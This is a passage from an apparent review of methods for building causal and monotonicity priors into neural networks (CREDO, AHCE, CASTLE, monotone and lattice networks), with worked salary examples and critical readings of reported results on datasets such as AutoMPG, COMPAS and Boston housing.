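This enforces exactly what the expert knows. The BMI network's slopes of 4, 4, 4 and 0 incur no penalty, whereas CREDO would require a target slope and push all four towards it. With several increasing inputs, the printed formula adds their slopes before checking the sign, so a slope of +3 for one input would hide a slope of −1 for another. *Physics-Informed Condition Monitoring of SiC Power Modules* (2026) avoids this by checking each input separately.

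Gupta and colleagues trained a network to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, and its curves never fell for 86% of people. Lattice networks, which are increasing by design, reached 100% and were slightly more accurate, but took over 16 times as long to train.

Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026), in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, explain why such penalties leave violations behind. Once a slope has the right sign the penalty exerts no force, so further training can push the slope back below zero before the penalty corrects it again. Violations can also survive between the points where the program checks. They trained 100 networks to learn an increasing function of one input, using a sign penalty at 200 points, and only 2 of the networks turned out to be increasing everywhere. (The violations were tiny, and affected 0.6% of the tested points on average.)

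The remedy is to train the main network together with a second network whose output can't be negative, so that the slope of the main network matches the second network's output. This gives the slope a target that is never negative but still adapts to the data. With this training, all 100 networks were increasing at every tested point, though their average error on the data was slightly larger (0.096 instead of 0.092).

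CREDO's fixed target gives similar protection. With a prior slope of 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the penalty starts to act when a slope falls below 0.9, long before it turns negative. That makes a violation less likely, but someone has to specify the prior slope.

### Turning a shape into a function

If the expert knows only the shape of an effect, Kancheti and colleagues search for its parameters. For an increasing effect, they assume a straight line, train a network with each of 10 to 20 slopes (for example, 0.1 to 2 in steps of 0.1), and keep the slope that gives the highest accuracy on validation data held out from training. For curved priors, they search over the formula's parameters in the same way.

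This works if the function that predicts best is also the causal one, but in the salary example it isn't. Suppose the expert says only that pay rises with seniority, and the search covers slopes from 0.5 to 2. The table shows the results when a strong penalty holds seniority's slope at each value and training fits education's slope freely. As before, education and ambition are independent; here each has a variance of 1.

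| Assumed slope for seniority | Learned slope for education | Mean squared validation error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| 1 (true effect) | 0 (true direct effect) | 1 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 |

The search picks 2, the value the network learned without any prior. The expert's shape was correct but did not change the result, because the validation data come from the same population as the training data and ambition distorts both in the same way. Holding out more data, or repeating the search with different splits, would give the same answer. Validation data from an experiment that assigned seniority at random would favour the true slope.

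Kancheti and colleagues tested the search on simulated data in which the true slope was 2. Of eleven slopes between 1 and 3, the true one gave the highest accuracy, 87.6%, compared with 87.0% for a network without a prior. But the network received all the confounders as inputs, so the best predictor was also the causal one. The margin was small too, since a slope of 2.2 reached 87.3%, a difference of about six records in a test set of 2,000. And it isn't clear that 2 was the right slope for this network, because it sorted outcomes into two classes, and the slope of a class score needn't equal the slope of Y.

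Ross and colleagues had already warned that validation accuracy can mislead when training and validation data share a confounder. They recommended strengthening their penalty until it was about as large as the prediction loss. In their tests, this gave the highest accuracy on data without the confounder. The same advice seems sensible for CREDO's λ₁, because choosing λ₁ by validation accuracy would tend to weaken any prior that conflicts with a confounded association.

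Janzing (2019), in *Causal Regularization*, goes further and calls cross-validation "pointless" for this purpose. In linear models with many inputs and hidden common causes, shrinking all the coefficients can reduce confounding, even with unlimited data, much as it reduces overfitting. How much to shrink depends on the strength of the confounding, which Janzing estimates from the pattern of the coefficients. The argument relies on an idealised model of how confounding arises, and Janzing asks readers not to quote the result without saying so. *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning* (2022) later proved, also for linear models and under a standard assumption about causal mechanisms, that the best amount of shrinkage for causal purposes is never zero.

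Kumar and colleagues estimate the target from the data instead of asking an expert. This is safe in some cases where a search for accuracy isn't. If human annotators assigned the labels by reading a text, everything that affects the label is in the text, so one can rewrite the text and compute the effect even if hidden factors influenced how people wrote. But in general, the same hidden confounders that affect the network can also affect the estimate. Kumar and colleagues prove that in a simple linear setting it is enough to rank the attributes' effects correctly. However, their proof is for a simpler penalty, which shrinks each attribute's weight in inverse proportion to its estimated effect instead of matching the effect itself. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) analyses a squared version of this penalty as ordinary weight shrinkage with a separate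 strength for each attribute.

An expert can often avoid the search. If a trial has measured the effect, its estimate can serve as the prior slope and its margin of error as the tolerance. If the expert knows only the direction, training can penalize slopes with the wrong sign without the expert supplying a number. In the salary example, such a penalty on education's direct effect would rule out the −1.

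## What have trained-in priors achieved, and what happens when they are wrong?

Kancheti and colleagues tested CREDO on four synthetic datasets, generated from known equations, and eight real ones. For each input with a prior, they compared the network's average causal effect with the prior's curve. Their main measure was the root mean square error, roughly the typical vertical gap between the two curves. They compared CREDO's results with those of an ordinary network trained only to predict well.

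They computed the effects with Chattopadhyay and colleagues' Taylor estimate, which for ReLU networks like theirs is little more than the output for one average record. The errors below therefore measure a network's behavior on an average record, and a small error doesn't guarantee that the network behaves that way for everyone.

### Data with known equations

The Sangiovese data simulate grape growing, and the network predicts whether the yield is above average. In the simulation's equations, acidity directly lowers the yield. Potassium and polyphenols (a group of plant compounds) have no direct effect but have a small total effect.

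| Input | Effect | Error, ordinary network | Error, CREDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium | direct | 0.216 | 0.000 |
| Potassium | total | 0.303 | 0.016 |
| Polyphenols | direct | 0.273 | 0.000 |
| Polyphenols | total | 0.325 | 0.008 |
| Acidity | direct | 0.600 | 0.064 |
| Acidity | total | 0.423 | 0.025 |

Accuracy fell from 82.95% to 82.60% (about seven of the 2,000 test records) with priors on direct effects, and to 82.10% with priors on total effects.

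The zero effects are the most convincing results here because they don't depend on the choice of scale. For acidity, the ordinary network's direct effect already had the right shape, with a correlation of 0.997 with the true curve. Only its scale was wrong, and the right scale is debatable for a network that scores two classes.

In a second dataset, on weather and air pollution, the effect of latitude on rainfall is shaped like an upside-down V. CREDO cut the error for latitude's controlled direct effect from 0.309 to 0.045, and accuracy rose from 80.75% to 82.00%. But when the prior was about the natural direct effect, the error for latitude rose from 0.309 to 0.400. In a third dataset, on signalling molecules in cells, five molecules don't influence the outcome, and CREDO reduced their effects in the network to almost exactly zero.

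The fourth dataset, on lung disease, shows that accuracy is a poor guide to the effects a network has learned. The prior was that lung cancer makes breathlessness more likely. The ordinary network's curve sloped the other way, with a correlation of −0.989 with the prior. CREDO raised the correlation to 0.964, and both networks had an accuracy of 85.20%. However, in the standard version of this dataset, lung cancer and tuberculosis cause breathlessness only through a variable that records whether a patient has either disease. If that variable is among the inputs, each disease has a direct effect of zero, and an increasing prior is correct only for the total effect.

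Kancheti and colleagues also compared CREDO with two methods that enforce only the direction of an effect: Gupta and colleagues' penalty on slopes with the wrong sign, and lattice networks. On the function log(1 + 2x), CREDO's error in the effect curve was 0.04, against 0.10 for the sign penalty and 0.27 for the lattice. CREDO had an advantage because only CREDO was given the logarithmic shape. The lattice's large error is also puzzling because its test loss was the lowest, 0.001 against 0.01 for the others. With a single input, the effect curve is the prediction curve shifted by a constant, so the most accurate network should have had one of the smallest errors.

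### Real data

On real data, Kancheti and colleagues had no causal graph, so they used priors about direct effects only.

| Data | Priors | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, CREDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending within two years) | zero for race | 67.9% | 67.1% |
| MEPS (use of medical care) | zero for race | 86.3% | 86.0% |
| Law school admission | zero for race and gender | 95.5% | 95.4% |
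| Adult (income above $50,000) | zero for race and sex, rising for hours worked and capital gains, peak at age 50 | 80.7% | 81.2% |
| Titanic survival | falling with age among the young | 81.0% | 81.3% |
| AutoMPG (fuel economy of cars) | falling for engine displacement, horsepower and weight | 88.1% | 87.3% |
| Boston house prices | falling for crime and nitrogen oxides, rising for rooms | 88.2% | 85.3% |
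| Car Evaluation (acceptability of cars) | rising for safety | 99.1% | 97.9% |

The priors reduced accuracy only slightly in most cases. Even the drop of 2.9 points for Boston is only about three neighbourhoods, because the test set has about 100. In the Car Evaluation data, safety was already closely associated with acceptability, so the ordinary network had learned the right shape without a prior. Kancheti and colleagues give this as an example where CREDO isn't needed.

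The root mean square error fell for every input with a prior. A second measure, the Fréchet distance, is the length of the shortest leash that lets a person walk along one curve and a dog along the other. This distance sometimes rose. For displacement in the AutoMPG data, it rose from 0.566 to 1.524, while the root mean square error fell from 1.144 to 0.212. For crime in the Boston data, the Fréchet distance rose from 0.181 to 1.951.

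The figures for ozone in the air pollution data suggest that something is wrong with the Fréchet distances reported for CREDO. There, the root mean square error under CREDO was 0.011 and the Fréchet distance was 0.991. The Fréchet distance can't exceed the largest vertical gap between the curves, so some gap must have been at least 0.991. For the root mean square error to be as low as 0.011, a gap that large could occur at only one point in more than 8,000, even if the curves matched perfectly everywhere else. More likely, the two measures compare curves with different baselines or scales. The Fréchet distances are then poor evidence that CREDO made the worst gap larger while making the typical gap smaller, and equally poor evidence for CREDO where they fell.

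### A target that the method chose

A bigger problem with the errors on real data is that Kancheti and colleagues compute some of them against curves they chose themselves. A zero effect gives a clear target, but for a rising or falling effect the expert supplies only the shape. They pick the specific curve by searching for the best validation accuracy, then use that curve as the ground truth.

A small error therefore shows that the penalty made the network match the curve, but not that the curve is the true effect. The ordinary network was trained without the curve, so it would have a larger error even if the curve were wrong. In an experiment on heart disease data, Kancheti and colleagues gave CREDO several increasing curves for the effect of cholesterol, and the network matched each one. At most one of these curves can be right, but the error would be small for all of them. They say this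 raises the question of how to validate a prior.

The direction of the ordinary network's curves is more informative because it doesn't depend on the tuning. For displacement, that network's curve had a correlation of −0.945 with the falling prior, so it predicted better fuel economy for larger engines. This is a mistake if the expert is right about the direct effect. But most of what people know about engine size is that cars with larger engines use more fuel, and those cars also tend to be heavier and more powerful. The effect of engine size is less obvious when weight and horsepower stay the same.

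### Noisy and unfamiliar inputs

A better test is to compare predictions with real outcomes under conditions that differ from training. Kancheti and colleagues added random noise to the test inputs:

| Variance of the noise | AutoMPG, ordinary | AutoMPG, CREDO | Sangiovese, ordinary | Sangiovese, CREDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 86.07% | 84.80% | 73.15% | 73.95% |
| 0.5 | 79.74% | 83.54% | 61.60% | 63.20% |
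| 1.0 | 68.35% | 79.74% | 55.45% | 56.00% |

The 11-point gain on AutoMPG is large, but it amounts to about nine cars in a test set of 80. On Sangiovese, with 2,000 test records, the gains were at most 1.6 points.

Kancheti and colleagues attribute the gains to the network having learned true causal relationships. A simpler possible explanation is that the penalty made the network's slopes gentler. Noise in an input changes the output by roughly the noise times the slope, so gentler slopes make a network less sensitive to noise, whether or not they are causal. Training a network with equally gentle but false slopes would distinguish between the two explanations.

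*Contrastive ACE* replaces the expert's prior with a general assumption, that features have similar effects on the label in every setting. Its network turns each image into a list of features, and a classifier turns the features into a label. The method computes the average causal effect of each feature at its value in the image, then penalises the network unless these effects are more alike for two images of the same class than for two of different classes. It needs no labels for the settings the images come from. Accuracy on an unseen setting improved only slightly over ordinary training:

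| Images | Ordinary training | Contrastive ACE |
|---|---|---|
| Digits rotated by unseen angles | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| Photos from an unseen collection | 77.8% | 78.1% |
| Pictures in an unseen style, such as sketches | 87.2% | 87.3% |

These results are averages of two runs, and the best model was chosen using validation data from the supposedly unseen setting. The method is also more similar to its rivals than it seems. It aims to align effects instead of features, but its classifier is linear, so the effect of a feature with weight w at value z is w times the difference between z and the middle of its range. Two images therefore have similar effects exactly when their weighted features are similar.

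The best evidence that priors help outside the training data comes from *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* (Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu, 2026). Its penalty is the squared gap between the network's partial dependence curve and the expert's. This allows individual cases to differ, whereas CREDO pushes every record towards the same slope. The penalty can also be applied at evenly spaced values of the input, including values that never occur in the training data. If the expert knows a formula but not its parameters, training alternates between fitting the network to the curve and fitting the curve to the network.

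One of Claes and colleagues' datasets relates the strength of concrete to its age and ingredients. The prior was that strength grows with the logarithm of age. They trained networks on at most 100 samples, none older than 15 days, and tested them on older concrete. Ordinary networks did badly, and so did networks with a penalty only at the ages in the training data. With the penalty at evenly spaced ages, the error was close to that of networks trained on concrete of all ages. They found similar results for the acidity of lakes and rivers, where the prior concerned alkalinity.

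Nobody knows the true curves for real data, so Claes and colleagues report only errors in predicting the measured outcome. This avoids the circularity in CREDO's evaluation. It tests whether the curve continues as the expert expected, but not whether the curve is causal, since an association produced by a stable common cause, such as the local bedrock in the case of water, would continue too.

### Gains from choosing the best run

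Some reported gains in accuracy are much weaker than they look. In *DIM*, Salim, Yu and Zhao (2025) propose a penalty called domain-informed monotonicity for inputs that should raise the prediction as they increase. For each such input, the method fits a straight line to the network's predictions. It then sorts the predictions from lowest to highest and penalises every step that is smaller than the corresponding step along the line.

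As printed, this penalty does not distinguish an increasing relationship from a decreasing one. Suppose a network predicts −1, −2 and −3 for inputs of 1, 2 and 3, so the fitted line has a slope of −1. Sorting the predictions from lowest to highest reverses the order of the inputs, so the predictions and the line both rise in steps of 1. The penalty is therefore zero, even though the network does the opposite of what the expert said.

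Salim and colleagues report reductions of 20–30% in the mean squared error when predicting taxi-style trips between districts of Chicago. They trained four kinds of network with a penalty on one of five inputs at a time, at five strengths. The headline figures come from the best of the five strengths in each case. Across all 100 combinations, the error was higher than without the penalty in 44:

| Network | Runs with a penalty | Runs with a higher error than the baseline |
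|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 25 | 16 |
| Three hidden layers | 25 | 20 |
| Five hidden layers | 25 | 7 |
| Convolutional | 25 | 1 |

Each kind of network had a single baseline result, so one unlucky baseline could make all 25 comparisons look good. That may explain why the convolutional network's error fell in 24 runs with no clear relation to the strength of the penalty. Its average absolute error, however, usually rose.

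### Race and its proxies

With fairness priors, satisfying the penalty comes closer to achieving what people want, because the target is a rule rather than an estimate. A bank required to ignore race does so if race has no direct effect on its model's output. But other inputs can serve as proxies for race, and a penalty on race's direct effect doesn't limit their influence.

Suppose a bank's staff used to give applicants from group B 10 points more than those from group A, solely because of their group. The groups are equally large, and 80% of group B live in the north of the city, while 80% of group A live in the south. A linear network trained on these scores correctly learns to add 10 points for group B and nothing for the district. If we add a prior that the group has no direct effect, the best remaining prediction is 8 points for an applicant from the north and 2 for one from the south.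 Group B then averages 6.8 points and group A 3.2. A gap of 3.6 points remains because the network now uses the district, which it previously ignored.

Kancheti and colleagues measured fairness by disparate impact, the rate of favourable predictions for a disadvantaged group divided by the rate for an advantaged one. A value of 1 means the two groups' rates are equal.

| Data and group | Ordinary network | CREDO |
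|---|---|---|
| Law school, gender | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Law school, race | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| MEPS, race | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| COMPAS, African American | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| COMPAS, Asian | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| COMPAS, Native American | 0.63 | 0.82 |

Fairness improved in five cases and got clearly worse for Asian defendants. The paper's formula uses the rates that would result from setting everyone's race to one value and then to another, so a network that ignored the entry for race would score exactly 1. The COMPAS values are far from 1. Either the entry still changes many predictions, even though its effect is near zero for the average person, or the ratios compare actual groups, which differ in their other inputs.

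They also compared CREDO with two standard methods for fair classification on the Boston data, using zero priors for the proportions of Black residents and of residents with low social status. Demographic parity difference is the gap in favourable predictions between groups, and its best value is zero.

| Method | Direct effect, Black residents | Direct effect, low status | Parity difference | Accuracy |
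|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 88.2% |
| Exponentiated gradient | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 77.5% |
| Grid search | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 86.5% |
| CREDO | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 86.3% |

The method with the smallest gap between groups gave the proportion of Black residents the largest direct effect, so the two goals can conflict. A prior on the total effect would address proxies that race influences, but it requires a causal graph and may also rule out acceptable indirect effects. Kancheti and colleagues mention college admission, where a demographic characteristic might legitimately affect the decision through test scores but not directly.

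### False priors

To see what a false prior does, Kancheti and colleagues told CREDO that race affects the use of medical care in the MEPS data:

| Prior slope for race | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.27% |
| 0 | 86.04% |
| −2 | 85.00% |
| 2 | 83.50% |
| 3 | 83.40% |

They conclude that incorrect priors reduce accuracy, as expected. But a drop in accuracy doesn't reliably show that a prior is wrong, because a correct prior can also reduce accuracy when the data are confounded. The worst slope here lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, as did the priors for Boston that they consider correct. In the salary example from the previous sections, even the true effects made predictions worse, because the network could no longer use the correlation with hidden ambition.

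In their simulated search for a slope, accuracy peaked at the true value of 2, but this result is no more reassuring. Accuracy was 86.95% with an assumed slope of 1 and 86.35% with 1.6, which contradicts their claim that accuracy improves as the assumed slope approaches the true one. The slope of 2 also beat a network without a prior by less than the roughly 0.75 points by which chance alone can move accuracy on about 2,000 test records.

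Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured more systematically how much direction constraints reduce predictive performance, though for boosted decision trees instead of networks. On five loan and bankruptcy datasets, the constraints lowered AUC by at most 2.9%, and by almost nothing on the largest datasets. Performance fell most on the dataset of Polish companies, where 41 of 64 inputs had constraints. The Brier score, which measures error in predicted probabilities, got about 13% worse on that dataset.

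These losses in performance are for priors that agree with the data. Koklev checked each direction against the training data and left inputs with mixed evidence unconstrained. A prior is most valuable when the data suggest the wrong direction, but such a prior would probably reduce performance more on test data from the same population.

Inexact priors can also be useful. Claes and colleagues found that their method tolerated errors in the expert's curve as long as the curve roughly resembled the true one. Even a vague prior greatly reduced the loss of accuracy outside the training range. *PRCD-MAP* (2026), a method for discovering causal graphs, learns how much weight to give imperfect priors. If that weight has to be learned from confounded data, however, a correct prior may get too little.

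### When the estimated effect is wrong

Kumar and colleagues' penalty uses effects estimated from the data instead of an expert's judgment. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* examines how much depends on those estimates. A shortcut is an input that predicts the outcome in the training data but not elsewhere. Shortcuts are hard to mitigate when they are correlated with causes that nobody has identified as causes.

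For example, let the outcome be u₁ + u₂, and let the shortcut s equal u₁ + u₂ in the training data only. A linear model can then predict perfectly from the causes, from the shortcut or from a mixture, and a light penalty decides between them:

| Penalty on the weights | Weight of each cause | Weight of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute values (L1) | 0 | 1 |
| Squares (L2) | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Squares divided by estimated effects of 1, 1 and 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
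| Squares divided by estimated effects of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The L1 penalty favors the shortcut because one weight of 1 incurs a smaller penalty than two weights. Dividing by estimated effects works very well if the estimates are right, but it can do worse than the plain L2 penalty if they are wrong.

The study's simulations, with four causes and one shortcut, gave similar results. When the shortcut was correlated only with known causes, which are exempt from the L1 and L2 penalties, every method worked. When the shortcut was correlated with unidentified causes, only the penalty based on effects worked, using supplied effects of 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else. This confirms that the penalty works when the effects supplied to it are correct.

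When models were trained to detect contradictions in real text, penalties strong enough to reduce their reliance on negation words as a shortcut also made their predictions worse. On coloured digits, a penalty of suitable strength removed the shortcut without harming predictions.

In a neural network, the penalties failed even in the easy case. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* suggests that depth weakens them and recommends simpler models. But they may have failed because they applied only to the weights of the first layer. A network can shrink those weights and enlarge the ones in later layers, leaving the shortcut's effect unchanged. CREDO penalises the slope of the final output, so a network cannot lower the penalty this way.

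## Can causal structure be built into the network itself?

CREDO penalizes a network for breaking an expert's rule, but only at the records the program checks. The alternative is to design a network that can't break the rule on any input, whatever its weights are. For the rule that the output must never fall as an input rises, *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) calls the two approaches soft and hard monotonicity. Soft constraints often fail on inputs unlike the training data.

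If an input should have no direct effect, one can simply leave it out. Guaranteeing an increasing effect takes more work.

### Networks that can only increase

Suppose a made-up network rates college applicants by their test score (s) and school grades (g):

- h1 = max(0, s + 2g)
- h2 = max(0, 3s + g − 4)
- Ŷ = 2·h1 + h2

All the weights are positive. (The −4 is a constant, so its sign doesn't matter.) If s rises, the sums inside both units rise. Since max(0, z) never falls as z rises, neither h1 nor h2 can fall, and Ŷ adds them with positive weights, so it can't fall either. This argument holds for any values of s and g and any number of layers. Salim and colleagues trace the idea to a 1993 paper by Archer and Wang. If the output should fall as an input rises, one flips the sign of that input first.

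Such a network can't represent an effect that changes direction, such as a U-shape or exclusive-or. In the earlier salary example, it can't learn the false negative effect of education, but the effect it learns for seniority is still too large.

The applicant network also can't represent diminishing returns. With g = 0, each point of s adds 2 to Ŷ at first and 5 once h2 switches on. A unit that has switched on stays on as s rises, so the slope never falls. Sartor and colleagues explain that non-negative weights with ReLUs can therefore produce only convex functions. Bounded activations such as the sigmoid allow a curve to level off, but they make training harder. They also cap the output, so the network can't continue a rising trend.

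Negative weights solve the problem. For example, the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises to 1 and then stays flat. Both of its weights are −1, and the second undoes the first's reversal of direction, so the function never decreases. Sartor and colleagues prove that four layers of non-positive weights with ReLUs are enough to approximate any increasing function. In the version they recommend, each layer applies its positive weights to σ(x) and its negative weights to σ(−x), where σ is the activation function. Training can then use weights of either sign, and the layer's output still never decreases as its inputs increase.

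Another approach is a lattice, a look-up table that stores the output at the corners of a grid and interpolates between them. Two inputs between 0 and 1 give four corners. The output never decreases as the first input rises if the value at (1, 0) is at least the value at (0, 0), and the value at (1, 1) is at least the value at (0, 1). A single table for 20 inputs would need over a million corners, so deep lattice networks stack smaller tables. According to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), lattice methods have been used in production ranking systems.

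One can also train an ordinary network and check it afterwards. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) adds a penalty during training and then verifies the result with mixed-integer programming, an exact search that covers all possible inputs. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) uses an automated theorem prover to find inputs that violate monotonicity, and guarantees that the final predictions are monotonic. These methods don't restrict the network's design, but Sartor and colleagues warn that verification can take a prohibitive amount of computation.

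Their comparison shows how little the choice of method matters on some data:

| Method | COMPAS, accuracy | Heart disease, accuracy | AutoMPG, mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights, sigmoids | 69.3% | 89% | 10.31 |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9% | 86% | 13.34 |
| Certified network | 68.8% | – | – |
| Layers that allow both signs | 69.5% | 94% | 7.34 |

On COMPAS, the simplest method comes within 0.2 points of the best. These figures measure prediction, so they don't show whether the networks learned the right effects.

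None of the newer designs is clearly best. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) uses networks that learn a separate curve for each connection, and forces each curve to rise by setting every coefficient to the previous one plus exp(ω), which is always positive. On standard benchmarks, this network led on some datasets and trailed on others. But when the target was an increasing polynomial of six inputs, the median error was 0.05 with the constraint and 16,063 without it. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) combines increasing networks by taking maxima and minima, which keeps the result increasing.

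### Connecting the inputs

Monotone networks still treat the inputs as unrelated, so changing one does not change the others. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* adds connections between the inputs, following a causal graph that the user supplies. The method is called AHCE (ante-hoc causal explanations) because the causal structure is there from the start of training. In the earlier example, the linear salary network was Ŷ = 2T + 3Z, where T is education and Z is seniority. Each extra year of education raises seniority by half a grade. AHCE would add a connection from T to Z and learn its weight, 0.5, from the data.

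Each pass through the training data has two phases:

1. The program freezes the connections between inputs and trains the rest of the network on the recorded values of all inputs.
2. The program enters recorded values only for inputs that have no causes in the graph. The network computes the other inputs in causal order, and training adjusts all the weights.

The loss in the second phase is

prediction loss + λ · Σ (recorded value − computed value)²

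where the sum runs over all records and all computed inputs. Without the second term, training could distort the link from education to seniority to get better salary predictions.

The first phase is needed to separate direct from indirect effects, because in the second phase seniority is always 0.5T, and a network that computed 3.5T without using seniority would predict equally well. The phases can also conflict if the outcome is a curved function of the inputs. If Y = Z², the first phase trains the network to square seniority. But the average of Y at a given T is (0.5T)² plus the variance of the noise in Z, and the second phase pushes the network's output towards that average.

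AHCE computes the natural direct and indirect effects of education from three outputs: one with both inputs at their starting values, one with only education changed, and one with only seniority changed, to the value that the new education would give it. Subtracting the first output from the second gives the direct effect, which is 2 in this linear network, and subtracting it from the third gives the indirect effect, which is 1.5. For other networks, AHCE computes the mean of each input under the intervention, recomputes the covariances, and applies Chattopadhyay and colleagues' Taylor estimate, so it has the same problems with ReLUs as that estimate.

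The printed procedure updates only the inputs that the changed input affects directly and resets all others to their usual means. In the chain smoking → lung cancer → "has tuberculosis or lung cancer", intervening on smoking would leave the last variable unchanged, so the procedure would miss the effect of smoking through that variable. An appendix to the paper instead includes every input on a path to the output, as the definition of an indirect effect requires.

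The supplied graph constrains only the relations between inputs. Every input stays connected to the output, so AHCE can still learn a direct effect that doesn't exist in the world.

### How well AHCE recovers effects

The main test used simulated data:

- W = a random number between 0 and 1
- Z = W/2 + noise
- X = −W − Z + noise
- Y = X³ + log(Z²) + noise

The table shows the average root mean square error in the total effects on this dataset and three others. "ACE" is Chattopadhyay and colleagues' method applied to an ordinary network.

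| Data | Integrated Gradients | ACE | Causal Shapley values | CREDO | AHCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| AutoMPG | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Lung cancer | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Sachs (proteins) | 1.05 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 1.05 | 0.22 |

On the synthetic data, most of the gain comes from W, which affects Y only through the other inputs. The error for W was 0.04 with AHCE, compared with 0.09 for ACE and 0.08 for CREDO. The best evidence that the connections between inputs help is that removing them raised both AHCE's error for W and its average error to 0.08.

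The comparison with causal Shapley values is unfair because they don't estimate total effects. In the salary example, even a perfectly calculated causal Shapley value for education would have an error of 0.75 when scored against the total effect.

In a separate test of indirect effects, AHCE showed no clear advantage over causal Shapley values. Its average error was slightly lower (1.67 against 1.72), but its Fréchet distance was slightly higher (2.86 against 2.80). The true total effect of W is the same as its indirect effect, yet AHCE's error was 0.04 for the total effect and 3.09 for the indirect effect. The two tests may use different scales. If they don't, the network must have learned a large false direct effect of W that cancels the error in its indirect effect.

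The results on the other datasets are weaker than the averages suggest:

- **Lung cancer:** AHCE's average error was 0.54 ± 0.33, so its lead of 0.02 over causal Shapley values is well within the noise.
- **AutoMPG:** nobody knows the true causal graph. The experimenters drew one themselves and asked the language model GPT-3.5 whether each arrow was correct. They then used this graph both to build the network and to compute the effects that counted as true. AHCE's lead also depends on a single input, the number of cylinders. Averaged over the other four inputs, ACE had a slightly smaller error (0.078 against 0.085).
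- **Sachs:** the lead is clearer here, at 0.22 ± 0.09 against 0.32.

Accuracy barely changed on the lung cancer and protein data. On AutoMPG, the prediction error rose from 0.008 to 0.013, though CREDO's was higher, at 0.016.

### Other ways to use a graph

*CASTLE* (Kyono, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2020) trains a network to learn a causal graph while it learns to predict Y, so it doesn't need a graph in advance. Each variable, including Y, has a subnetwork that is trained to predict it from all the others. The subnetworks share their middle layers, and the loss adds up the prediction errors, a penalty that favours few connections, and a penalty on causal loops.

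The loop penalty turns a yes-or-no property of a graph into a number that training can reduce. Let M be the matrix whose entries are the strengths of the connections between variables. The penalty is

(trace of exp(M ⊙ M) − number of variables)²

If one variable affects a second with strength a, and the second affects the first with strength b, the trace is 2 + a²b² plus higher powers of ab. The trace minus 2 is zero only if a or b is zero, which means there is no loop. The same idea works for loops of any length.

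Kyono and colleagues compared CASTLE with standard ways of preventing overfitting, such as dropout. Their main results cover 12 tasks from 11 real datasets. CASTLE did best on 11 of the tasks, sometimes by very little. But the tests measured prediction on data from the same population, not causal effects. Kyono and colleagues also acknowledge that the learned graph may be wrong if an effect of Y predicts it better than its causes do. A CASTLE network trained to predict BMI could therefore still rely on trouser size.

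Russo and Toni's extension, described in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2024), lets experts correct the graph. The program puts the corrected graph back into the network and shows the experts the result, and the process repeats until the program and the experts agree.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Performance of Neural Networks Through Causal Discovery*, arrange the whole network according to the causal graph. An algorithm proposes a graph from the data and experts correct it. Variables with no causes in the graph become the inputs, and the network predicts all the variables downstream of them, not just Y. Users can add penalties like CREDO's for any arrow. Predicting the variables and satisfying the penalties can pull the weights in opposite directions, so the training method removes the conflicting part of each gradient.

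On the Boston house price data, this causality-informed network had a mean squared error of 0.081, compared with 0.117 for an ordinary network and 0.101 for CASTLE. With the uncorrected graph, the error was 0.187, far worse than the ordinary network's. Removing three arrows in the graph and adding one reduced the error to 0.091, and penalties on the direction of effects reduced it further to 0.082.

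The new graph gave the network three more inputs, which is a simpler explanation for much of the improvement than the value of causal knowledge, the explanation Zhang and colleagues favor. Removing the three arrows turned access to highways and the share of residents with low social status from predicted quantities into inputs, and adding the arrow from crime to house prices made crime an input too. A network with these extra inputs may predict better even if the new graph is no closer to the truth.

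Causal estimates can also enter the loss directly. Youssef, Doehner and Beyerer, in *Regression via Causally Informed Neural Networks*, assume that the graph is known and use it to estimate a treatment effect τ. A standard check that adds random variables to the data gives a second estimate, β. Their causal loss is

(Ŷ − τ)² + (τ − β)²

Both estimates are fixed before the network trains, so the second term can't influence the weights. The first term is odd too, because it pulls individual predictions towards τ, which the paper calls a treatment effect but defines as an average outcome under an intervention. A treatment effect is usually a difference between two outcomes. Prediction error fell on all three datasets, for example from 2.52 to 1.70 on data about infant health, but the method also gives the network extra input features, and the paper doesn't test the causal loss alone.

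### Wrong and incomplete graphs

Any method that takes a graph from the user depends on the graph's arrows being correct. AHCE, like causal Shapley values, gives no warning when an arrow points the wrong way. In the earlier example, where education and seniority have a correlation of 0.5, reversing the arrow between them changes education's total effect from 3.5 to 2 and seniority's from 3 to 4.

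*Use What You Know* (2026) demonstrates this with a pretrained model that estimates causal effects and accepts whatever parts of the causal graph the user knows. Given the false assumption that the outcome causes the treatment, the model produced the answer that follows from that assumption, which was wrong for the actual system. It couldn't use the data to correct the mistake because they contained no evidence about the direction. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) uses a causal model to generate altered medical images as extra training data. Reversing the arrows in the graph removed that model's advantage, and it did only as well as the worse of two methods that ignore causal direction.

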